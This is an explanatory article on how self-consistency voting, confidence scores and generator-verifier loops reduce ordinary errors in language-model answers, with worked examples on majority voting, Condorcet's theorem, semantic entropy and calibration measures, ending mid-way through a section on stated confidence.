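# Self-consistency voting, confidence scores and generator-verifier loops: what they catch in language-model outputs and what they cannot establish

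## Sampled answers, verdicts and kinds of error

Self-consistency voting, confidence scores and generator-verifier loops are three kinds of method for reducing mistakes by large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. All three rely on getting more judgments from models. Voting collects many answers to one question and returns the most common. A confidence score is a number attached to an answer, meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. In a generator-verifier loop, one model call writes an answer and another judges it, and the answer goes back for revision if the judgment is unfavorable. Researchers disagree about how far these methods can replace a check that other people can repeat, such as running a test or putting a proof through a proof-checking program. The subject here is ordinary error, as deliberate attempts to deceive a judge raise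 separate problems.

### From sampling to a final answer

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it scores each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. In an example from Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), "Paris" might have a probability of 92% after "The capital of France is", while after "I enjoy eating" the probability spreads over many foods. The software can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding), which in principle gives the same text every time, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. The random draw is called sampling, and the text from one complete run is a sample.

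A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the standard formula. If token i has score uᵢ and the temperature is T, then

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature (T) of 1. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and raising it to 2 gives about 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so two samples on the same question can diverge after a few words and finish with different answers. Agreement between samples therefore depends partly on the temperature, and near zero almost any model will repeat the same answer whether or not it is correct.

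Current systems usually write out some reasoning before they answer. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a model calculating the price of three pairs of shoes at $40 each and two shirts at $20 each, with 10% off the total. The model adds $120 and $40 to get $160, subtracts $16 and answers $144. A reader can inspect this reasoning, but it may not be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Xiao and Zhu point out that a model can use a memorised shortcut and still print what looks like a perfect deduction.

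To compare samples, a program has to pull the final answer out of each one, a step called extraction. Simply taking the last number in the text can credit the model with a correct answer it never gave, because a number from the working may happen to match the expected result. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) rejects that rule for this reason. Its procedure looks for an answer that the model has put in a marked box and accepts an explicit "the final answer is" as a fallback. It then tests whether two differently written expressions are equal, if necessary by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. Without a test like this, a program that counts answers would treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

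Extraction can also fail outright. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), which evaluates small models on mathematics, records unreadable answers separately from wrong ones but counts both as incorrect in its accuracy figures, so a low score can be partly due to formatting.

Repeating the whole procedure many times on one question produces an answer distribution, which is how often the model gives each possible final answer. Most of the argument about voting and confidence is about what we can infer from the shape of this distribution.

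An answer counts as right if it matches the ground truth, the answer that the question's setters accept as correct. Benchmarks come with an answer key, but someone using a model on a new problem has none and so wants a substitute. Even with a key, checking the final answer doesn't test the reasoning behind it. Xiao and Zhu give a "solution" to 2x + 4 = 10 that reaches the right answer, x = 3, through a nonsensical argument. It says that x must be half of 10, which is 5, and then subtracts 2.

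An error is always judged against some reference, such as an answer key, and occasionally the reference is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions, and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option marked as wrong, and in six of those seven the key was in error or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, and the key was correct for most of the 160 questions.

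### Verdicts and their uses

A verdict is any output of a method that indicates whether to accept an answer or how far to trust it. Examples are a winning vote, a score of 0.9 and a verifier's "this is correct". People use verdicts in three ways, and a method that works well for one use can work badly for another.

One use of a verdict is to select which answer to return from, say, twenty samples. Selection needs only a ranking of the candidates, so scores that are all far too high do no harm as long as the right answer ranks first. Selection can't help when every candidate is wrong.

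Another use of a verdict is to flag a doubtful answer. The verdict determines whether the system shows the answer, withholds it, or passes it to a person or a more expensive model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, notes that developers now use agreement between samples in this way, although it began as a method of selecting answers. Flagging requires comparing answers to different questions to identify which are more doubtful, and ranking the candidate answers to a single question provides little information about that.

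In a generator-verifier loop, one model or model call, the generator, produces a candidate answer, and another, the verifier, judges it. The verifier either approves the answer, which ends the process, or sends it back for revision, often with comments. A false acceptance is the approval of a wrong answer, which the loop then returns as verified. A false rejection is the rejection of a right answer, which may lead the generator to replace it with a wrong one.

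### Scattered, repeated and shared errors

A scattered error varies from sample to sample. The model might make an arithmetic mistake in one and overlook a condition in another, so the wrong answers rarely match. A repeated error is the same wrong answer in most or all of a model's samples. A shared error is the same wrong answer from several different models.

Ding lists some possible reasons why random sampling can keep producing the same wrong answer: a memorised rule of thumb, a common misconception, a systematic fabrication, or a preference for an option because of its position in the list. In each case, the wording varies between samples, but the same fault affects them all. It is unclear how much each cause contributes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) suspect misconceptions in the training data or biases from later stages of training, but leave the question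 open.

Published figures depend on where a study draws the line between scattered and repeated errors. Tan and colleagues use a strict rule. They take the model's greedy answer, draw 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5, and count a wrong answer as "self-consistent" only if all 16 responses mean the same thing. Ding uses a looser test, drawing 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1 and calling a case "confidently wrong" if at least 80% of the samples agree and no more than 30% are correct. A wrong answer that appears in 60% of samples meets neither standard, yet it would win nearly every large vote. The broader definition, "most or all", is therefore the useful one for judging verdicts, but percentages from the two papers don't measure the same thing.

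A model may repeatedly make an error that no other model makes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors by the strict rule. Shared errors are nevertheless common by a different measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options to choose from, random picks would match a third of the time. Real pairs chose the same wrong option substantially more often, and one pair of closely related models did so 97% of the time.

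### The misread question

In some wrong answers, every step is correct, but the model has solved a different problem from the one the user posed.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built a test set of such traps by altering well-known problems. One uses the classic puzzle in which breeding rabbits multiply along the Fibonacci sequence, but specifies that the pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A model without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be "temporarily" infertile, and worked out the Fibonacci sequence. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models similarly noted that a trivial question resembled the Birthday Paradox and then applied the elaborate textbook solution. OpenAI's o3 did better there when the question contained more distracting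 material, apparently because this material made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

The problem also arises outside trick questions, including in research mathematics. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's own verifier narrowed the answers to 212 that were potentially correct. Human mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had intended. The other 50 were valid mathematics but solved a different problem, often a much easier one.

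The 50 misreadings usually occurred because a technical term had more than one accepted meaning and nobody had given the agent the database's conventions. In a few cases the printed statement was wrong, once because Erdős had misstated his own problem. A misreading is a mismatch between the answer and what the asker meant, and either the agent or the asker can be at fault.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) extends the idea, proposing that whenever a model answers without enough knowledge, it is answering a misinterpreted query. This fits a question with a false premise, which a model may answer as though the premise were true. It fits less well when a model invents a date, because the question was clear and the model lacked the knowledge. The narrower sense is the one that matters for verdicts, since a judge who checks the argument line by line may find no error.

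Polished writing doesn't help a judge much either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy and damaged the substance of the reasoning, but the explanations remained just as coherent.

### Three example questions

Three invented questions serve as test cases for the methods. The percentages are shares of a very large number of samples from a model at a fixed temperature.

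| | Correct answer | Most common wrong answer | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 40% | 10% | five more wrong answers at 10% each |
| Question B | 30% | 60% | 10%, other wrong answers |
| Question C | 5% at most | 95% | whatever remains |

On Question A, the model is wrong more often than right, but its errors are spread across six different answers, each far less common than the correct one. On average, twenty samples would contain about eight correct answers and about two of each wrong one.

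The model repeats an error on question B. Twenty samples would contain about twelve copies of one wrong answer and about six correct answers. The model can evidently solve the problem, but its most frequent answer is wrong.

In Question C, the model misreads the question. In 95% of the samples it gives the same well-argued answer to something the user did not ask, as in the infertile rabbits example. This is a repeated error, like the one in Question B, but it is listed separately because the argument holds up for the question the model answered, whereas the argument for the wrong answer to Question B may not hold up at all. The strict rule of Tan and colleagues would often miss even this case, because at a 95% share the chance that 15 independent samples all agree on that answer is about 46%.

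A user who sees only the samples doesn't know which of the three situations applies.

### Evidence that others can check

Checkable evidence is an artefact, such as a formal proof or a test, that anyone can recheck without trusting the model that produced it. A verdict gives only the outcome of a judgment.

The factorisation of a large number is a good example, and the best-known case is much older than computers. In the nineteenth century the French mathematician Édouard Lucas announced that, by his calculations, 2⁶⁷ − 1 was not prime. His method could show that a number had factors without finding them. In October 1903 Frank Nelson Cole went to the board at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and, as Corry tells it in *From number theory to e-commerce* (2015), worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 by hand without saying a word. Then he multiplied two other numbers in longhand and got the same result.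 Cole's paper, *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903), ends with the equation:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147573952589676412927 = 193707721 × 761838257287

Cole had reportedly spent "three years of Sundays" finding the factors. Checking them takes one multiplication, which can be done without judging Cole, his method or his false starts. The multiplication proves only that the number is composite. Establishing whether the two factors are prime requires a further check.

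### Four positions

Supporters of voting argue that correct answers recur across samples while mistakes vary, so a system should return the most common answer. Supporters of confidence scores argue that a model can indicate which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Supporters of generator-verifier loops argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a second model call can catch errors and get them fixed. Supporters of external checks argue that a model's verdict, however often repeated, cannot replace evidence that other people can recheck.

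## The case for voting: correct answers recur and mistakes scatter

Supporters of voting expect correct answers to recur because a model can reach the right answer by several routes, while its mistakes lead to many different wrong answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method they named self-consistency.

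### The procedure

Self-consistency starts from a single prompt that asks the model to reason before answering. A program sends the prompt m times at a temperature above zero, and no run sees the output of another. The program extracts the final answer from each sample, ignores the reasoning, and returns the answer with the highest count:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

Here aᵢ is the final answer in sample i. The term 1[aᵢ = a] equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a, and argmax picks the answer with the most votes.

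Five samples for the shopping problem, whose correct total is $144, might give $144, $160, $144, $148 and $144. The $160 answer omits the discount, and the $148 answer applies it only to the shoes. The vote returns $144. Most writers call this majority voting, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. Ties are common with few samples, so the program needs a rule for breaking them, such as taking the answer that came first.

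The method requires no training, no labelled examples and no second model. The samples can run in parallel, so the wait is about as long as the slowest sample takes, but the number of generated tokens grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, m.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues compared voting with the greedy answer to the same prompt on tests of arithmetic, common sense and symbol manipulation. They drew 40 samples per question and averaged the results over ten runs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% for Google's PaLM-540B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

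Weaker models gained less. The accuracy of the smallest, UL2-20B, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. On a task that required joining the last letters of four words, it scored zero with and without voting, since a vote can't return an answer the model never produces.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each sample by the probability the model assigned to it. With probabilities normalised for length, the weighted vote scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain count. The normalised probabilities were so similar across samples that the weights hardly mattered. Later researchers have tried other weights, but the plain count remains the usual baseline.

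### Condorcet's theorem

The classic argument for voting dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options. He assumed that each voter is right with the same probability p and that the voters err independently. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

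Suppose three voters are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such voters, the majority is right 92.2% of the time. The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger groups do worse.

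Repeated samples from a model are independent in a narrow sense, because each run is a fresh draw from the same distribution. But p applies to a single question, while benchmarks report an average over many. A model that scores 70% might have a 70% chance on every question, in which case voting over three samples would raise its score to 78.4%. Or it might always answer the same 70% of questions correctly and always miss the rest, and then voting would not change its score. Real models fall between these cases, so a model's average accuracy doesn't determine how much it can gain from voting.

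### The most common answer

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes. As Roitman points out, even if a model is right only 30% of the time, the right answer can win the vote if the wrong answers are diverse enough.

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes a short proof of the general rule. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the chance that the right answer outvotes a particular wrong one goes to 1 if the right answer is more probable and to 0 if it is less probable. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) studies the limit of unlimited samples, where a model's voting accuracy is the share of questions on which its most probable answer is correct. It also shows that the number of samples needed to identify that answer grows with the inverse square of its lead over the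 runner-up, so halving the lead roughly quadruples the number needed.

The three example questions illustrate both directions. The table gives the chance that a vote returns the right answer, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | Question A (right 40%, each wrong answer 10%) | Question B (right 30%, one wrong answer 60%) | Question C (right 5%, one wrong answer 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 5% |
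| 5 | 60% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 92% | 7% | practically 0 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | practically 0 |

Voting turns Question A from a probable failure into a near-certain success. It makes Question B worse, because a single sample has a 30% chance of being right and a large vote has almost none. On Question C, voting does little harm because a single sample was already unlikely to be right. A large vote on B or C still gives a stable result, with about 60% or 95% of samples agreeing on the wrong answer, and further sampling only confirms it. More samples reduce the uncertainty about which answer the model gives most often, but they provide no other information about whether that answer is right.

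When a model usually gets a problem wrong, voting can still return the right answer, as in Question A, but most of the time it doesn't. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight samples per problem from eight open models on five benchmarks. Where fewer than half the samples were right, the vote still returned the right answer about 10% of the time for models using extended reasoning and 14% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Voting returned a wrong answer on at most 0.2% of the problems that a model mostly got right.

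### Averages that hide losses

Voting can raise average accuracy on a benchmark even when it lowers accuracy on many of the questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because some questions gained a great deal, up to 66 percentage points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, while the largest losses were 47 and 46 points.

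These were small models on a test that was very hard for them, and Llama's starting accuracy was close to the 25% that guessing would give. The proportions would be different for a strong model on easier questions, but voting would still lower accuracy on any question where the model's most probable answer is wrong.

Average accuracy can even rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose half the questions in a two-option test have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.45. One sample scores 67.5% overall and three votes score 69.9%, because accuracy on the easy half improves quickly. With more votes, accuracy on the other half slowly falls towards zero and the overall score approaches 50%. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with showing that mixed difficulty can produce such reversals, and proves that a voting curve may change direction any number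 of times. Roitman's statement that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples is therefore true of many benchmarks but not in general.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result for voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has essentially no chance of making that many correct moves in a row.

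Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. Each call received the rules, a written strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It had to return the next move and the resulting position, which were passed to the following call. Accepting one wrong answer would have thrown off all the later moves, so the system held a vote on every move.

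The system didn't fix the number of votes in advance. It sampled until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, which takes few samples when they agree and more when they split. To calculate how reliable this is, the researchers assumed the worst case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same rival answer. If a single vote is right with probability p, and p is above one half, then

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

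The formula follows from a symmetry. Swapping right and wrong votes throughout any sequence in which the right answer wins gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Each original sequence has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as the swapped one. The odds of a right verdict are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1.

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the odds of a correct result are 9³ = 729 to 1, or about 99.86%. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from one in ten to one in 730, and needs about 3.7 votes per move on average. Over a million moves, that would still leave about 1,400 mistakes, and a 95% chance of a perfect run would require a lead of eight. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate on single moves was much lower, on the order of one in a thousand. At that rate, a lead of three leaves roughly one chance in a billion of a wrong verdict per move. The method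 scales well because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The system also discarded any reply that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens, and sampled again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that when a model's reasoning went wrong early, its reply tended to run long and break the format. In their data, the error rate rose sharply to about 10% in replies longer than roughly 700 tokens. Discarding bad replies instead of repairing them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which is the main danger to a vote. The filter also included a modest external check, in which the program accepted a new position only if each of the 20 disks appeared in it exactly once.

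The run finished without an error, though one move needed 18 votes. In the published replies for that move, the wrong answers made the same illegal move because the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end. But they gave the resulting position in two different forms, which the program counted as separate answers. This split the wrong votes, and the right answer won.

Meyerson and colleagues state the condition for voting to work: on each step, the model must be likely to produce the right answer, and no wrong answer may be more likely. A single move resembling Question B would probably have ruined the run. The puzzle suited this condition because its steps were much alike, the prompt supplied the strategy, and the researchers knew every correct move, so they could measure error rates before starting. In two trial runs on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times.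 The run's success is strong evidence that voting can make a model extremely reliable at carrying out a known procedure. It is not evidence about devising the procedure, though in a preliminary experiment the model also broke the problem into parts and got a perfect score on multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers.

### Answers in free text

Deciding whether two answers match is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters and harder for almost everything else. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) shows a vote of 99 samples from Llama 3.1 8B on who wrote the novel *Intensity*. Stephen King received 47 votes and Dean Koontz, the actual author, received 42. One more vote went to "steven king", which the program counted as a different answer. The misspelling didn't affect the result here, but a few variant spellings could change the winner of a closer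 vote.

Two explanations, summaries or computer programs will hardly ever match word for word, so counting exact matches doesn't work for them. One extension, Universal Self-Consistency, puts all the candidate replies into a new prompt and asks the model to choose the one most consistent with the rest. Oh and Lee (2026) tested this with ten candidates per question in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*. Across seven benchmarks, the model's choice belonged to the largest group of agreeing replies 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. A random choice did so 75% to 86% of the time, so the model's choice improved on chance by only two to four percentage points.

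Oh and Lee's alternative appends a few specially trained tokens to each reply, uses them to produce a numerical summary of the reply's meaning, and picks the reply whose summary is closest to the others. Its choice belonged to the largest group of agreeing replies 93% to 97% of the time, and the method added less than 1% to running time. For the long answers, GPT-4.1 decided which replies agreed, so that result depends on a model's judgment. The accuracy gains were modest. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B from 54.5% to 57.9% and left the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 unchanged at 82.3%.

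A plain vote count requires no judgment beyond extracting the answers. Voting on free text loses this advantage because the result also depends on how a model groups replies by meaning.

### Gains and costs on recent models

Models have improved greatly since 2022, and voting now adds a lot on some tests and very little on others. Komiyama and colleagues collected at least 80 answers per question from open models released in 2025 and used them to estimate how accurate voting would be with an unlimited number of answers. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 somewhat easier competition problems.

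| Model | Test | One sample | Unlimited voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPQA Diamond | 64.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GPQA Diamond | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 95.4% | 96.0% |

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the AIME figures are coarse. Still, both models gain more on AIME than on GPQA Diamond, and the answer format is a likely reason. Wrong answers can scatter far more widely among a thousand integers than among three wrong options. Althoubi measured how often two wrong samples on the same problem gave the same answer. For two Qwen3 models, each run with and without extended reasoning, the rate was 10% to 26% on AIME problems and 61% to 77% on GPQA Diamond.

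Voting has fewer errors to correct when a model is strong. In Althoubi's data, going from one sample to eight on MATH-500 added 1.1 percentage points of accuracy for reasoning models, which were already close to 95%, and 3.5 for the others. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, so a small gain in points can still be a worthwhile reduction in errors.

*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that 15 samples raised Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500, cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.4% but using about 15 times as many tokens. Three samples were enough to reach 99.2%. Loo concludes that the method has become wasteful, but whether the gain justifies the extra tokens depends on how serious an error would be. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, 20 samples raised the score of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite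 by only 0.4 points. In both experiments, a second model merged the samples instead of simply counting votes.

The evidence on other commercial models is weaker. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, reports that GPT-5.2 rose from 78% to 90% on GSM8K with five samples and then slipped to 86% with 20, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78% to 74.3%. The test used only 100 questions, and the rise to 90% was the only statistically significant change in accuracy. A starting score of 78% is also suspiciously low for such models on grade-school problems, since DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 98% in the same experiment. Mehta cut replies off at 1,024 tokens and took the last number in the text when a reply had no marked answer. In an unfinished calculation that number can easily be an intermediate result, so Claude's apparent decline may come from the measurement.

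Most questions don't need many votes, so much of the sampling can be avoided. Komiyama and colleagues stop sampling once the leading answer is statistically secure. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of about three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred. Bahuguna tried a cruder rule on GPQA Diamond, accepting the leading answer if at least 75% of the first eight samples agreed and otherwise drawing 64. This rule matched the accuracy of the full vote with 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama.

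A system that could predict which questions benefit from voting would do much better than one that always votes. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the best possible result for two very small models, using the answer key to decide for each question whether to take a single answer or a vote of five. This ideal rule scored 9% to 74% higher in relative terms than voting every time, and used less than a third of the computation. Without the key, a system would need some other sign that the leading answer is wrong.

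## The case for confidence scores: a model can signal when it is likely to be wrong

Supporters of confidence scores argue that wrong answers tend to come with lower probabilities, weaker agreement between samples or lower stated confidence. A system can use these signals to rank answers, pass doubtful questions to a person and, given some labelled examples, limit its error rate.

### Five kinds of score

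The cheapest score uses the token probabilities that the model computes anyway. Multiplying them gives the probability of the exact text, but long answers then always score low, so researchers often take the geometric mean:

score = [P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ)]^(1/n)

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.78. Neither score shows whether the 0.5 reflects a choice between two facts or merely between two phrasings. Extended reasoning makes these scores less informative because, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes, a model typically commits to an answer in its reasoning, which inflates the probabilities of the final answer's tokens.

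P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when a second prompt asks whether its own answer is true. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, ask the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1 and use the probability of the token "1" as the score. This adds only about 20 tokens of input and one of output. If the model gives "1" a probability of 70%, the score is 0.7, although the printed reply would be 1.

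A model can also output its confidence as a number ("85%") or in words ("fairly sure"). This works with any chatbot because it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

Agreement is the share of samples that give a particular answer, usually the most common one. Voting already produces this score, but it can be too low when a question has several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming an over-the-counter headache drug. If 12 of 20 samples name ibuprofen, six name acetaminophen and two are wrong, 18 are right, but acetaminophen scores only 0.3. On the paper's test questions, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48% to 62% as the number of right answers went from one to six, while its average agreement score fell from 0.51 to 0.36.

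The fifth score, semantic entropy, measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings.

### Semantic entropy on ten answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers, group them by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and the researchers used GPT-3.5 to judge this. In the simpler version of the method, the probability P(c) of a group is its share of the samples, and

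entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times in ten different wordings. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten answers meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero. An entropy calculated from the exact wordings would be ln 10, or 2.30, in both cases, because no two answers are worded the same.

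The result depends on how the method groups answers. In one published example, it put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that vary when the model is asked the same question again. They say it does not address errors a model makes consistently.

### Calibration and ranking

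Three standard measures grade a confidence score against an answer key. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

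Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A score can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong. Score X is 0.7 for all ten, while score Y is 0.99 for the right answers and 0.95 for the wrong ones.

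| | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (ten bins) | 0 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Score X is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same number, so nobody can use it to find the three wrong ones. Score Y is badly overconfident, yet a cutoff at 0.97 separates every right answer from every wrong one. With a few labelled examples, a developer could also correct Score Y's overconfidence by mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.95 to 0, but no such mapping can make Score X separate right answers from wrong ones.

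Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report a real score that resembles Score Y. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. After faulty and already solved problems were removed, 87 remained. The average forecast was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would have earned. But its forecasts ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the 17. The ranking estimate is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of which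 used closely related arguments.

In the original experiments, semantic entropy separated correct from incorrect answers better than the three alternatives below. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all very weak by current standards. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller today.

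### Why next-token training can produce calibration

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, not to report confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that its answer distribution should often be calibrated anyway.

Training reduces a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the text that follows. Suppose that on some group of questions a base model gives 70% of its probability to its top answer, counting all wordings together, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we treat all other answers as one alternative, the average loss is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss.

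The theorem doesn't establish whether real models reach that point, so the researchers assume that training finds any improvement that is easy to learn. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can estimate its own answer distribution before it writes the first token. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but much less plausible for a long calculation, where the answer depends on working the model has not yet written.

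The experiments largely support this. In more than 650 evaluations, the researchers drew 50 samples per question and took the share of samples with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration failed on mathematics when models reasoned step by step. On grade-school problems, base models that reasoned were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

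Post-training, the additional training that turns a base model into an assistant, also often broke calibration, usually by making the model overconfident. This is the main objection to the case for confidence scores, since nearly everyone uses post-trained models and most of these now reason before answering. The type of post-training matters. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between answers.

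Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found that post-training worsened calibration in three model families, and they used the base model to correct it. Their simplest method feeds the assistant's answer to the base version of the same model and uses the average probability it gives the answer's tokens as the confidence score. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced calibration error from 0.17 to 0.03 on TriviaQA, but on a harder set of questions the error was still 0.30, down from 0.53. The method requires access to the base model, which the leading commercial developers don't generally offer.

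### Stated confidence near the top of the scale

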